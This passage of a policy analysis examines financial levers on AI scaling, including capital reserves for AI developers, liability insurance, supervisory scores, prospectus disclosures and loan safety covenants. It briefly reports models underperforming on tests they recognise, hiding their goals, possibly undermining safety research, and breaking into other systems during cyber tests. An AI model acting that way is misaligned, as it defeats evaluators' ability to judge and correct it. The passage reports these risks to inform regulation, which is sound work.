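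Some people cite this shift as a reason to lower bank capital requirements, so that banks can compete with private credit. Barr instead wants stronger rules for unsafe practices at nonbanks. Applying similar rules to banks and nonbanks would make it harder for AI borrowers to escape a capital charge by changing lenders. The rules would also have to cover insurers, which supply much of the money for private credit. Even then, hyperscalers could still sell bonds to investors around the world.

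Moving risky loans out of banks can improve financial stability. The Bank of England notes that some nonbanks are better placed than banks to make risky loans, because their investors have committed money for longer or can bear losses more easily. Bank depositors expect to get all their money back whenever they ask for it. A rule that moved every AI loan from banks to private credit funds with patient investors might protect depositors well without delaying any data centers.

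A capital rule would slow AI most when private credit funds were also unwilling to lend, because neoclouds and data-center developers would then have few other places to borrow. There were signs of this in November 2026, when Radar Digital reported that the Bank of England had found some private credit funds becoming more selective about AI projects and trying to reduce their existing holdings.

But regulators normally try to keep banks lending at that point. The Bank of England cut its countercyclical buffer to zero after the Brexit referendum in 2016, and again when the pandemic began in 2020, so that banks would not restrict credit too sharply. If AI lending collapsed and threatened the wider economy, a financial stability regulator would probably loosen the capital rules just as they began to slow AI construction.

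## Should AI developers hold capital against the harm they might cause?

Bank capital rules affect AI developers only through their lenders. Governments could instead make each developer hold its own reserve, which would be larger if its models were more dangerous. The largest developers could afford the reserves required by the most detailed proposal so far, so the rule would work only if regulators could measure danger well enough to reward careful developers.

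### Chatwell's proposal

Peter Chatwell, a former investment-bank trader who now works on making AI systems explainable, proposed in July 2026 that AI developers be required to hold capital against the harm they might cause. Chatwell compares frontier developers to bank trading desks before the 2008 financial crisis. After the crisis, stricter capital rules and personal accountability for senior managers gave banks a reason to listen to their risk managers. Alignment researchers at AI companies have no such backing, and part of their pay is in company shares, so they gain when the company grows quickly.

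Chatwell would set the reserve as a percentage of the revenue a developer earns from tokens, the small pieces of text that customers pay to have models read and write. The percentage would rise with a model's capability and fall with the strength of the evidence that it was safe. The table applies Chatwell's illustrative percentages to a developer with $50 billion in token revenue.

| Type of model | Evidence of safety | Reserve, share of revenue | Reserve on $50 billion |
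|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Mathematical proof covers more than 80% of outputs | 1–3% | $0.5–1.5 billion |
| General, audited | Standard tests, outside experts' attempts to make it misbehave, some proof | 5–10% | $2.5–5 billion |
| Highly capable, unverifiable | Little or no proof | 20–35% or more | $10–17.5 billion or more |

OpenAI's annualized revenue is about that large, though not all of it comes from tokens. The company could set aside $10 billion to $17.5 billion immediately, but at the rate it is using up cash, it would need new investors about three to five months sooner.

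The developer could keep the reserve in government bonds. If its shareholders expected a return ten percentage points higher than the bonds paid, a top-tier reserve would cost them $1 billion to $1.75 billion a year, and a middle-tier one $250 million to $500 million. Moving from the top tier to the middle one would save $500 million to $1.5 billion a year. That gives the developer some incentive to move, but a small one for a company with an operating loss of $13.5 billion in a single quarter.

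Chatwell expects investors to add to the pressure. They would see that the reserve had to grow as models became more capable, and would pay less for shares in a developer that could not show its models were safe. Chatwell thinks developers would then spend longer testing and improving new models, but would still race each other.

A reserve requirement would slow scaling only if developers had to hold the reserve in cash or safe bonds that they could not spend. Bank capital rules do not require this. A bank's capital is money from its shareholders, and the bank can lend it out. OpenAI had no debt in mid-2026, so it would have easily met a bank-style requirement and could still have spent the money on chips.

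A reserve based on revenue would also fail to cover models that earn none. A developer could use its most capable model only for its own research, or give the weights away, and hold nothing against the harm the model might cause.

### The judgment-proof problem

The economic case for such rules comes from Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage can lose only $30,000, and so has no more reason to be careful than someone who might cause $30,000 of damage. Shavell calls people and companies in this position "judgment proof". They take on too many dangerous activities and may be too careless in each one, because:

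expected payment = probability of harm × the smaller of the harm and the company's assets

Suppose a developer has $100 billion to lose and a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay only $1 billion of it. A safety program that cost $2 billion a year and halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year but save the developer only $500 million, so the developer would have no financial reason to run it.

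Putting $17.5 billion of existing cash into a reserve would not change this, since the developer would still have $100 billion to lose. If it raised the $17.5 billion from new investors, the program would save it about $590 million, still far less than the cost. The reserve would mainly stop the developer from spending the money before victims could claim it. Moving down a tier could matter more. At the top of the range, it would save another $1.5 billion a year, just enough to make the program worthwhile.

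Whether frontier developers are judgment proof depends on the size of the disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay that much, but many AI startups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic have since raised far more than $20 billion each. But Anthropic owes its suppliers about $441 billion in payments it cannot cancel, and if it went bankrupt, victims would have to compete with those suppliers for what was left.

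Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, doubts that a lack of assets is the main problem. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. This intuition rests on three things that holding more cash would not change: developers believe they are in a race with enormous stakes, their safety research also benefits rivals who didn't pay for it, and young industries attract overconfident founders.

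### Mandatory insurance and the nuclear example

Governments could require insurance instead of a reserve. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, describes a person with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of damage. Without insurance, they expect to pay $1,000. A law requiring $500,000 of coverage would raise the cost to a $5,000 premium. If the insurer charges careful customers less, reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves $500, compared with $100 without insurance.

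In Shavell's model, requiring insurance works better than requiring a minimum level of assets if insurers can see how careful their customers are. If they can't, insurance can make customers more careless, because the insurer pays for the accident and the premium stays the same. A minimum level of assets may then be the better rule.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 has required the owners of American nuclear reactors to carry insurance. Owners buy $500 million of private coverage for each reactor site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 reactors share the extra cost, up to about $158 million per reactor, according to the US Congressional Research Service (CRS 2025). *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a guide from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, puts the total available at more than $16 billion. The Act also caps the owners' liability.

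In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) argues that this system made insurers act almost like regulators. Insurers send specialized engineers to inspect plants and share recommendations with the owners. The owners also formed an institute that inspects plants, and it once got a utility's top executives fired by telling the board that they had ignored warnings. Each owner has a reason to support these checks because an accident at any plant could cost all of them money.

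Nuclear insurance is a better model for making AI safer than for slowing it down. The cap on liability helped encourage private investment in nuclear power. Reactor owners also pay for the second layer of coverage only after an accident, so it ties up no money in advance.

### Would anyone insure frontier AI?

Trout's 2025 proposal would apply only to the few developers at the frontier. Each would need at least $2 billion of coverage for specific catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers would probably not offer much more than $500 million on their own. Trout therefore proposes that governments encourage the developers to set up a jointly owned insurer, and threaten to make insurance companies share the risk if no such insurer is formed.

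Even at a premium of 10 percent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, much less than Chatwell's top-tier reserve. The insurer would influence developers mainly through inspections and the practices it required.

Trout would not let developers meet the requirement by self-insuring or by holding a minimum amount of assets, since they would still judge their own risks too optimistically. Chatwell's reserve is a form of self-insurance, but this objection is weaker if outsiders choose the tier.

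Chatwell thinks insurance would be less efficient than a reserve. For premiums to keep up with changing risks, investors would have to trade protection against misalignment (AI acting in ways people did not intend), and Chatwell doubts anyone would sell it. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that hedge funds and other specialist investors might provide this protection by buying catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest, but investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Insurers already use these bonds for natural disasters and cyberattacks.

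An AI disaster is difficult to specify. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), nobody has issued catastrophe bonds for AI losses because the market has no accepted trigger for payment. A developer might shut down a faulty model before it did much damage, for example, so a shutdown would be a poor measure of what insurers owed.

### Can regulators measure the danger?

Insurers can estimate the cost of car accidents from millions of past claims, but AI has not yet caused a catastrophe for them to learn from. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts cannot list the possible disasters, let alone give each one a probability, and that they tend to assume the future will resemble the past.

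Chatwell wants independent researchers to produce and check the measures of danger. One measure would be the share of a model's outputs that they could prove correct. This suits mathematics and some computer code, but most advice and conversation can't be proved correct. A correct output can also be dangerous, since a program written for a cyberattack might meet its specification exactly. Chatwell accepts that proof alone doesn't show a model is aligned, and would also use behavioral tests and attempts to make the model misbehave.

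With as much as $1.5 billion a year at stake, developers would have a strong reason to improve their scores without making their models safer. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, explains that banks did something similar by choosing favorable assumptions when they calculated their own risk weights. International rules now require a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5 percent of what a standard formula gives. Regulators could set a similar floor for AI reserves, but they would first need a standard formula for measuring how dangerous a model is. Mehta also cites evidence that models can underperform on tests they recognize, which could put a dangerous model in too low a tier.

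A percentage of revenue is easier on small companies than a fixed minimum. Shavell points out that a fixed minimum can exclude companies that could pay for the harm they are likely to cause. For example, a chemical plant might cause several million dollars of damage in the worst case but have expected losses of only about $100,000. Even with a percentage, a startup in the top tier would have to set aside at least 20% of its revenue, which would be far easier for Alphabet. Yet at Chatwell's rates, a startup with $100 million of revenue and a very dangerous model would hold only $20 million to $35 million. Lowering the percentage for small companies would leave even less money to cover the harm.

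### Extinction and the comparison with banks

A capital reserve could not compensate anyone for human extinction, so it could help only by making developers more careful beforehand. Trout argues that precautions against smaller catastrophes would probably reduce the risk of extinction too, if the two have similar causes. For disasters too large for commercial insurers to cover, Trout suggests that the government could charge developers premiums, which would work like a tax on dangerous activities.

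One reader of Chatwell's proposal objected that banks hold capital because they lend to others and can spread financial losses directly. AI companies don't finance the economy this way, and people who worry about misalignment mostly fear extinction and lost livelihoods, not financial losses.

Chatwell agreed that the other harms matter more, but replied that money is something policymakers can control, and perhaps their only means of pressure. Fines would be less effective, because developers would be unlikely to save for them in advance if that lowered shareholders' returns. Chatwell also suggested charging the businesses that use AI models for the risk of misalignment, so that developers would have to compete on safety as well as ability.

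The reply shows how a reserve might make developers more careful even though they are not like banks. But direct safety rules and criminal penalties, both on Shavell's list of remedies, could also put pressure on developers. The objection shows that financial stability is a poor justification for the reserve. Its purpose would be to protect the public from dangerous models, even if their developer's bankruptcy would not harm the financial system.

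### Bank-style supervision without a reserve

Mehta's paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, also borrows from bank regulation, but its "buffers" are limits on how developers use their models. It covers models that developers use internally, which are often the most capable and the least regulated. Chatwell's reserve would not cover many of these, because they earn no revenue.

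Under Mehta's plan, developers and outside testers would report dangerous abilities, security breaches and signs of misalignment to a government office. The office would pass each report to independent experts with a response plan ready. It would also look for risks that no single developer could see, such as the same trick getting past two companies' safeguards. If capabilities rose quickly across the industry, the limits would tighten for every developer, much as bank regulators can raise capital requirements during a credit boom.

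Each model would get three scores. The first estimates how much damage it could do:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are numbers between 0 and 1. In Mehta's example, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations scores 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach. Multiplying the three gives 3.15 × 10²⁵, which is below the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. The office uses these higher values and gets 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts the model in the strictest tier. A developer that disclosed more might stay in a lower tier.

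The second score counts hours of expert testing. The model has had 1,680 hours, but the developer's own staff did most of them, so the total counts as only 588 of the required 1,000. The third score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, and the model scores 0.62, below the required 0.75. The developer must therefore stop the model from changing code that other systems use, add no new users or tools, and pay for an independent evaluation.

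Google could fund Chatwell's reserve out of its profits, but it could not pay to avoid these limits. The limits apply to finished models, though, so they would not stop a developer from buying chips or training a larger model. They would slow scaling mainly if the developer relied on the restricted model for its research.

*Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* also proposes supervision without a capital charge. Developers would fund a self-regulatory body like FINRA, which regulates American brokers. The body would be under government oversight and could require expert testing before a model's release.

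Mehta's system would start as a voluntary trial, because the American agencies Mehta has in mind have no power to demand such reports. Mehta also acknowledges that the scores would be estimates based on other estimates and could give false assurance. A central bank can lend to banks in a crisis if their capital proves too small, but governments would have no equivalent remedy once a dangerous AI system had spread.

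## Could disclosure rules and limits on investors slow AI scaling?

Disclosure rules and limits on investors would probably slow AI scaling only slightly. Most current proposals aim to prevent a financial crisis, and some could make borrowing cheaper for the strongest companies. Warnings about dangerous technology may not deter investors. Anthropic told investors that AI might threaten humanity's existence, and they paid more for its shares than the company had planned to ask.

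### Revealing debts and revealing dangers

A disclosure rule could make companies reveal their finances, such as debts, guarantees and future rent. It could instead make them reveal the dangers of their technology, such as failed safety tests or models that break into other computers. Neither rule would stop anyone from training a model. Any slowdown would have to come from people who read the disclosures and then withheld money, asked for a higher return or pressed for other limits.

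Better financial information can lower some companies' borrowing costs. Suppose half of a group of data-center owners have a 1 percent chance of defaulting each year and the other half have a 4 percent chance, but lenders can't tell them apart. If lenders lose 60 percent of a loan when a borrower defaults, they must charge everyone about 1.5 extra percentage points to break even. Once the companies disclose their finances, the safer ones pay 0.6 points and the riskier ones pay 2.4. Lenders might lend as much as before but lend more of it to the safer companies.

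Disclosure could reduce total lending if it showed lenders they had taken more risk than they realized. A fund might own a neocloud's bonds, part of a data-center loan and a stake in a private credit fund without knowing that all three depended on Google's guarantees. After adding up its exposure to Google, it might refuse the next deal.

Information about a model's dangers could worry investors because accidents lead to lawsuits, new laws and delayed products. But a dangerous model may also be very capable. In early November, Anthropic added to its prospectus that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Meeting the definition would trigger extra safety rules at the company, but an investor could just as easily see it as a sign of faster growth.

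### What are the proposals for?

Ramzanali's *After the AI Crash* proposes reforms for Congress to prepare now and adopt after a crash. If circular investment turned out to be a direct cause of the crash, Congress would ban suppliers from buying shares in their own customers. It would also ban large debt deals that hide where the money came from, stop listed companies from shifting debt out of their financial disclosures, and make all data-center financing public. Ramzanali wants to keep one company's failure from spreading and to let investors see their risks. Construction would probably have slowed already by the time Congress adopted these rules.

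Ramzanali also wants to separate AI developers from data-center owners. The proposal follows the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated American banks that took deposits from firms that dealt in securities. The reason, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Congress Should Start Planning for a Potential AI Crash Now*, is that the same few companies own or invest in both AI models and data centers, which leads them to build too much.

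In a January letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and other lawmakers asked the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury secretary, to investigate AI debt. They feared that neoclouds would fail first and that the losses would spread to banks, insurers and pension funds. In an April speech, Warren criticized AI companies for seeking government help instead of borrowing less and growing more slowly (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Remarks at Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Event*, 2026). Her proposals, none of which was about dangerous AI models, were stronger limits on Wall Street, a digital regulator, higher taxes on large technology companies, more American manufacturing and an end to bailouts.

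The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, wants to protect savers from a market downturn by keeping pension funds and other big investors out of speculative data-center securities. Its *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks* suggests that the government could make pension funds sell securities whose collateral depends on data centers, hold fund managers to stricter legal duties, or make them report their holdings of these securities.

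None of these proposals appears to have advanced in Congress since the November 2026 elections. The AI bills that Democrats plan for the new Congress deal with testing and liability.

### Which proposals would slow AI anyway?

A ban on circular investment would hurt OpenAI most, because several of its largest investors, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, are also its suppliers. OpenAI has already had trouble finding enough buyers for its latest share sale. Anthropic would also lose funding. Companies in the AI chip supply chain agreed to buy $26 billion of its shares alongside its listing, according to *Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO* (Parekh, 2026). That was 22 percent of the roughly $118 billion Anthropic raised in its latest share sales. Demand was strong enough, though, that other investors might have bought many of those shares.

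Ramzanali doesn't expect a ban to end AI investment. Suppliers would pay their spare profits to their shareholders, some of whom would reinvest the money in AI through more diversified funds. The ban would also cover only share purchases, so Broadcom, for example, could still guarantee the debt on chips that Anthropic leases.

Stopping companies from shifting debt to separate vehicles might make some data centers cheaper. Meta's auditor gave special attention to the accounting for Hyperion but approved it. If Meta had been required to report Hyperion's $27 billion of debt as its own, its long-term debt at the end of 2025 would have been $86 billion instead of $59 billion. Meta would have looked riskier to lenders, but it would have had less reason to pay an extra percentage point of interest to borrow through a separate vehicle. It could have sold ordinary bonds and built the same data center.

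A rule requiring AI developers and data-center owners to be separate companies would affect Google, which most financial measures would barely affect. Google's model developers would have to rent computing power, and the new owner of its data centers could rent the same chips to OpenAI if OpenAI offered to pay more. The split might delay Google while it reorganized, but the world would have as many chips as before, and the model developers would still have plenty of money if they kept the search business. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent nearly all their computing power, so the rule would change little for them.

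Making pension funds sell their data-center securities would leave builders with fewer buyers for their next loans. Suppose pension funds would have supplied a fifth of the $8 billion of debt in the earlier $10 billion project. The owner would need to raise that $1.6 billion from other investors. If attracting them raised the interest rate on the whole $8 billion by a quarter of a percentage point, the project would pay $20 million more a year, about a third of its spare cash.

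How much AI finance the rule covered would depend on how it defined a data-center security. By October 2026, owners had sold $22 billion of bonds backed by data-center rents or mortgages that year, equal to only 3 percent of the four largest hyperscalers' planned capital expenditure for 2026. A broader rule could include the debt of vehicles like Hyperion and pension funds' stakes in private credit. According to the January letter, state pension plans in New York and Pennsylvania had invested in a $7 billion digital infrastructure fund run by Blue Owl. The main federal pension law does not cover state plans, so Congress would have to pass a new law for them or leave the decision to the states.

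Extending the rule to shares would probably have even less effect, since climate divestment barely changed what companies paid for capital. Federal policy is also moving the other way. Warren complained in April that the Trump administration was trying to put more private investments into Americans' retirement accounts, which would add buyers for AI debt.

### What securities law already requires

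American companies that sell shares to the public must describe their material risks and the large payments they have committed to make. Under a standard the Supreme Court set in 1976, information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Court said in 1988 that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on how likely it is and how much it would affect the company.

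Under the materiality standard, a risk matters only as much as it affects investors. Anthropic's listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). A 1 percent chance of a disaster that made its shares worthless would be an expected loss of about $15 billion to shareholders. The figure would be the same whether the disaster killed a thousand people or everyone on Earth, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Even so, a 1 percent chance of shareholders losing their whole investment is probably material, so existing law may already require companies to disclose some catastrophic risks.

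The law does not require a company to reduce the risks it discloses. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has neither approved the shares nor judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate. But investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. The State of AI, an industry website, points out that Anthropic's warnings about extinction, which had long helped its brand, carry legal liability in a prospectus.

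Listed companies must also report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule covers a company's own systems and data, so it might not require a developer to report that its model broke into another company's computers if the break-in didn't endanger the developer's own.

Private companies have far fewer disclosure duties. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not decided in June when to list. Its draft prospectus is still confidential and can remain so until 15 days before the company starts pitching the shares to investors, so outsiders can't yet compare its warnings with Anthropic's. Many data-center vehicles avoid public filings by selling their debt only to large professional investors. Ramzanali's disclosure rules would therefore add the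 most information about these vehicles.

Lawmakers can also require safety disclosures whether or not investors consider the information important. A California law that took effect in January 2026 makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the warnings in Anthropic's listing document take up more than 90 pages, or about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 words in Meta's. Anthropic warned of existential risk and disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

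Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warnings about its own safety work. Claude models do a growing share of the company's safety research, so misaligned models could undermine it. Models have also become better at hiding their goals or behavior, so Anthropic may find it harder to tell whether they are safe. The company adds that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

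The prospectus is less clear about whether Anthropic would slow down. Mills reports that it includes a warning that the abilities of Anthropic's models may advance faster than its safety measures. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that, in an earlier draft, Anthropic told investors that the returns on safety spending were uncertain and that it needed to keep releasing models to compete. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' profits against its mission and the people it affects, so its directors have some legal room to delay a product.

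Mowshowitz doubts they would use it. He thinks Anthropic is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow frontier development unless the whole industry does. Its business plan also depends on using AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger, while Mills calls its warnings the most extreme in the history of listings. Both could be right, because warnings that are extraordinary for a prospectus could still understate the danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent.

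Investors still bought the shares. Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but sold them at $83. They opened at $111.50 the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). The financial disclosures did not deter buyers either, although the November amendment had revealed $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases.

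We can't tell from the share price what investors would have paid without the warnings. Anthropic had also been talking about these dangers for years, so many buyers learned little from them. An unexpected report of a serious accident would be a better test. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Axios, 2026), Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the investment firm Siebert, said that operational and security failures were a much bigger concern than extinction. Malek cited CrowdStrike, a security company whose shares fell sharply after it released a faulty software update. Details of a model's break-ins might therefore affect investors more than a general warning about the danger to humanity.

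### Does disclosure change what companies do?

Research on mine safety suggests that disclosure rules can change how companies operate. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made listed American mining companies include their safety records in financial reports, although the government already published the same records online. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with those of companies the rule did not cover. Safety citations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent, relative to the other mines. Output per worker fell by about 0.9 percent.

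Britain began requiring listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions in 2013. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8 percent relative to the others, with no significant change in their profit margins.

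In both cases, disclosure seems to have made companies more careful without shrinking their businesses much. A similar rule for AI might lead developers to test models more thoroughly while still buying chips at almost the same pace. That would help safety but do little to slow scaling.

Disclosure may also be less effective for AI than for mines and polluters, which report numbers that outsiders can compare. Federal inspectors count safety violations in much the same way at every mine, whereas AI developers choose many of their own tests. Regulators could ask every developer to report how often its models escaped a test environment, but they would also need to set a minimum amount of testing. Otherwise, a developer could improve its record by testing less.

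## Can lenders and investors make safety a condition of funding?

A lender can make almost any demand as a condition of a loan, including that the borrower have its AI models tested, but no major lender to AI projects appears to ask for this. A safety condition would most affect a developer that borrowed directly and still needed more money, but data-center landlords and chip owners owe much of the debt behind frontier AI. Shareholders have put forward proposals about AI at technology companies, mostly requesting reports, but the proposals have failed.

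### What lenders check now

Lenders mainly want to know whether a project will earn enough to repay them. Reuters reported that as lenders became more cautious in November 2026, they tested whether projects could keep paying through a recession. They also checked what services the borrower had promised, when the site had to open and how easily customers could reduce or cancel their orders. In Asia, financing increasingly depended on a site's electricity supply, its readiness for construction and the quality of its tenants' commitments, as Asthana (2026) reported in *Data centre lenders tighten scrutiny as Asia's power constraints bite*. Coen (2026) reported in *With Data Centers, Lenders Are Getting a Lot More Selective* that local opposition also made financing harder.

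None of these checks covers the safety of the tenant's models. Insurers look more closely at the models. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for AI errors since 2018 and examines how often a model is wrong before setting a price. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, has AI agents tested for faults such as leaking private data or obeying malicious instructions. Both insurers assess products that businesses use, and neither decides whether a developer may train a larger model.

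Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the world's largest shareholders, has published broad expectations for companies in *Responsible artificial intelligence*, by Tangen and Smith Ihenacho. The fund holds boards accountable for how their companies develop AI. Companies should be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems, and should let outsiders verify and regularly audit them. Systems that pose particularly severe risks should have additional controls. But the fund does not say which tests a model must pass, or that it will sell its shares if a company falls short.

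### A loan condition about chips

The closest precedent for a safety condition concerns export rules. In November 2026, Citigroup and JPMorgan added terms to a possible loan of up to $6.6 billion for Bridge Data Centres, a Singapore-based company owned by the investment firm Bain Capital. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reports that the terms make Bridge responsible for following American chip rules and could let the banks declare a default if they find a breach. Bridge once sold computing power to Megaspeed, which American authorities are investigating over alleged chip smuggling to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Bridge has since replaced it with another customer.

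The banks were willing to hold a landlord responsible for what happens in its buildings, but they had a law to refer to. A bank can check whether a tenant is on the US government's list of restricted companies, whereas there is no similar list of models that are too dangerous to train. About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders also said their firms had not changed their terms, so a borrower that disliked the clause might be able to borrow elsewhere.

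### How a safety covenant could work

A delayed-draw loan would suit a safety covenant because the borrower takes the money in stages and the lender can withhold the next installment. CoreWeave arranged a $2.6 billion loan of this kind in August 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*. The neocloud Lambda arranged one for $1 billion in October, according to the same newsletter's *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt*.

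Suppose a frontier developer borrows $3 billion for chips in three equal stages. It promises not to train any model above a set capability until outside evaluators have done certain tests. Nobody can measure the capability of a model that doesn't exist yet, so the contract needs a substitute, such as the number of operations planned for the training run or a test score predicted from smaller runs. The evaluators would test the developer's strongest existing model and examine the safeguards planned for the next one. Since the prediction could be too low, the contract might also require tests during training.

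The lenders would choose the evaluator and the developer would pay, much as borrowers pay for the engineers who inspect construction sites for banks. The evaluator would decide whether the developer had completed the tests and met the agreed standard. Refusing the evaluator access to an unreleased model would count as a failure.

If the developer started training anyway, the lenders could respond in several ways, depending on how much they had already paid out.

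| Lenders' response | After the first $1 billion | After all $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the interest rate by one percentage point | $10 million more a year | $30 million more a year |
| Stop further payments | $2 billion withheld | Nothing left to withhold |
| Demand early repayment | $1 billion due | $3 billion due |

Suppose the tests would take three months and the new model should earn $500 million a month. Waiting would postpone $1.5 billion of revenue, so the developer would rather pay an extra $10 million in interest. Losing access to $2 billion in funding might persuade it to wait, unless another lender stepped in. Once the lenders had paid out the full loan, they could only demand their money back. If that would bankrupt the developer, they might forgive the breach to avoid a loss.

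Lenders can waive a breach of a safety covenant fairly easily. Large loans usually come from a group of lenders, and holders of a majority of the debt can typically waive a covenant, so a bank that cared about safety could be outvoted by banks that didn't. A bank that insisted on safety terms might also lose the deal to a competitor. Asthana (2026) writes in *Data-centre debt faces a reckoning over leverage and refinancing* that competition to finance digital infrastructure was already testing the protections that lenders could obtain.

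### When the borrower is only the landlord

The same covenant works badly if the borrower owns the data center and rents it to the developer. The borrower may not know what the developer is training and has no right to order a test. If the developer skips the tests, the borrower pays the higher interest. If the lenders withhold the rest of the loan, construction stops, and the developer may be able to cancel its lease because the building is late. The lenders' own action would then have cost them the income they were counting on, while the developer could train its model at another site.

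Lenders could solve part of this problem by putting the testing requirement in the direct agreement they often sign with a large project's main customer. At a site like Abilene, though, Oracle would have to pass the requirement on to OpenAI. The landlord and its lenders are also in a weak position to insist, because the loan is attractive mainly for the tenant's promise to pay rent.

A guarantor has more influence. Google could refuse to guarantee debt on the chips that Anthropic leases unless Anthropic accepted outside tests, and Google would have money at risk if Anthropic failed. But Anthropic would have good reason not to let a competitor decide when it could train its next model. An independent evaluator would make such a condition easier to accept.

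### The Equator Principles

The Equator Principles already give banks a working model for screening projects. Ten banks adopted these voluntary rules in 2003 to limit the environmental and social harm from large projects such as dams, mines and pipelines. More than 100 financial institutions now follow the rules.

A bank sorts each project by how much harm it could do. For projects in the highest-risk group, the borrower must study the likely damage, consult the people affected and write a plan to limit the damage. An independent expert reviews this work, and the borrower promises in the loan contract to carry out the plan. If the borrower breaks the promise, the bank first helps it correct the problem and can later declare a default. Banks could extend this system to AI by putting data centers for the largest training runs in the highest-risk group. At present, a review would cover a data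 center's water use and pollution but not the models inside it.

Some evidence suggests that pressure from lenders can change a project's design. In 2005, a scientific panel examined Sakhalin-2, an oil and gas project off Russia's Pacific coast whose owners were seeking loans from public and commercial banks. The company then moved its planned undersea pipelines about 20 kilometers to avoid a feeding area for endangered gray whales. It did not move a drilling platform that also worried the scientists.

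Banks have had less success in stopping projects. The Dutch bank ING withdrew from financing a pulp mill in Uruguay in 2006, but other lenders funded it and the mill opened the next year. In 2017, ING, BNP Paribas and Norway's DNB sold their shares of a $2.5 billion loan for the Dakota Access oil pipeline, which the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe opposed. The borrower already had the money, and the pipeline was carrying oil within months.

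These are individual cases, and the principles' reporting rules make it hard to measure the overall effect. Banks must publish how many projects they financed in each risk group, but not how many they refused or what they made borrowers change. Scholtens and Dam, two Dutch economists, compared banks in 2007 and found that those that had adopted the principles were larger and had better-rated social policies. This is little evidence of the principles' effect on projects, since banks with better policies may have been the ones that chose to join.

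Citigroup and JPMorgan, the banks behind the chip clause, left the Equator Principles in March 2024 along with Bank of America and Wells Fargo. The four said they would keep their own standards for screening projects, but banks could leave a voluntary AI version of the principles just as easily.

### Interest rates tied to targets

Lenders can also reward good behavior with lower interest rates. In 2017, the Dutch company Philips arranged a €1 billion credit line whose interest rate would fall if its sustainability rating improved and rise if it worsened. Many companies have since signed sustainability-linked loans, often with targets for emissions or workplace safety. Borrowers can spend the money on anything, not just a specific project such as a wind farm.

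The reward is usually small, often around 0.05 percentage points. On the $3 billion loan, that would be $1.5 million a year, which might not cover the cost of the tests. Du, Harford and Shin studied these loans in *Who Benefits from Sustainability-linked Loans?* and found no clear improvement in borrowers' environmental and social performance afterward.

A bigger penalty doesn't guarantee a better result. The Italian power company Enel sold bonds that would pay investors an extra 0.25 percentage points of interest if it missed its 2023 emissions target. It missed the target, partly because Italy burned more coal during the gas shortage, and paid the extra interest. A similar penalty would be a small fee for a frontier developer that skipped a test. Lenders would also earn more if the developer failed, so they would have little reason to enforce strict standards beforehand.

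### What shareholders have asked for

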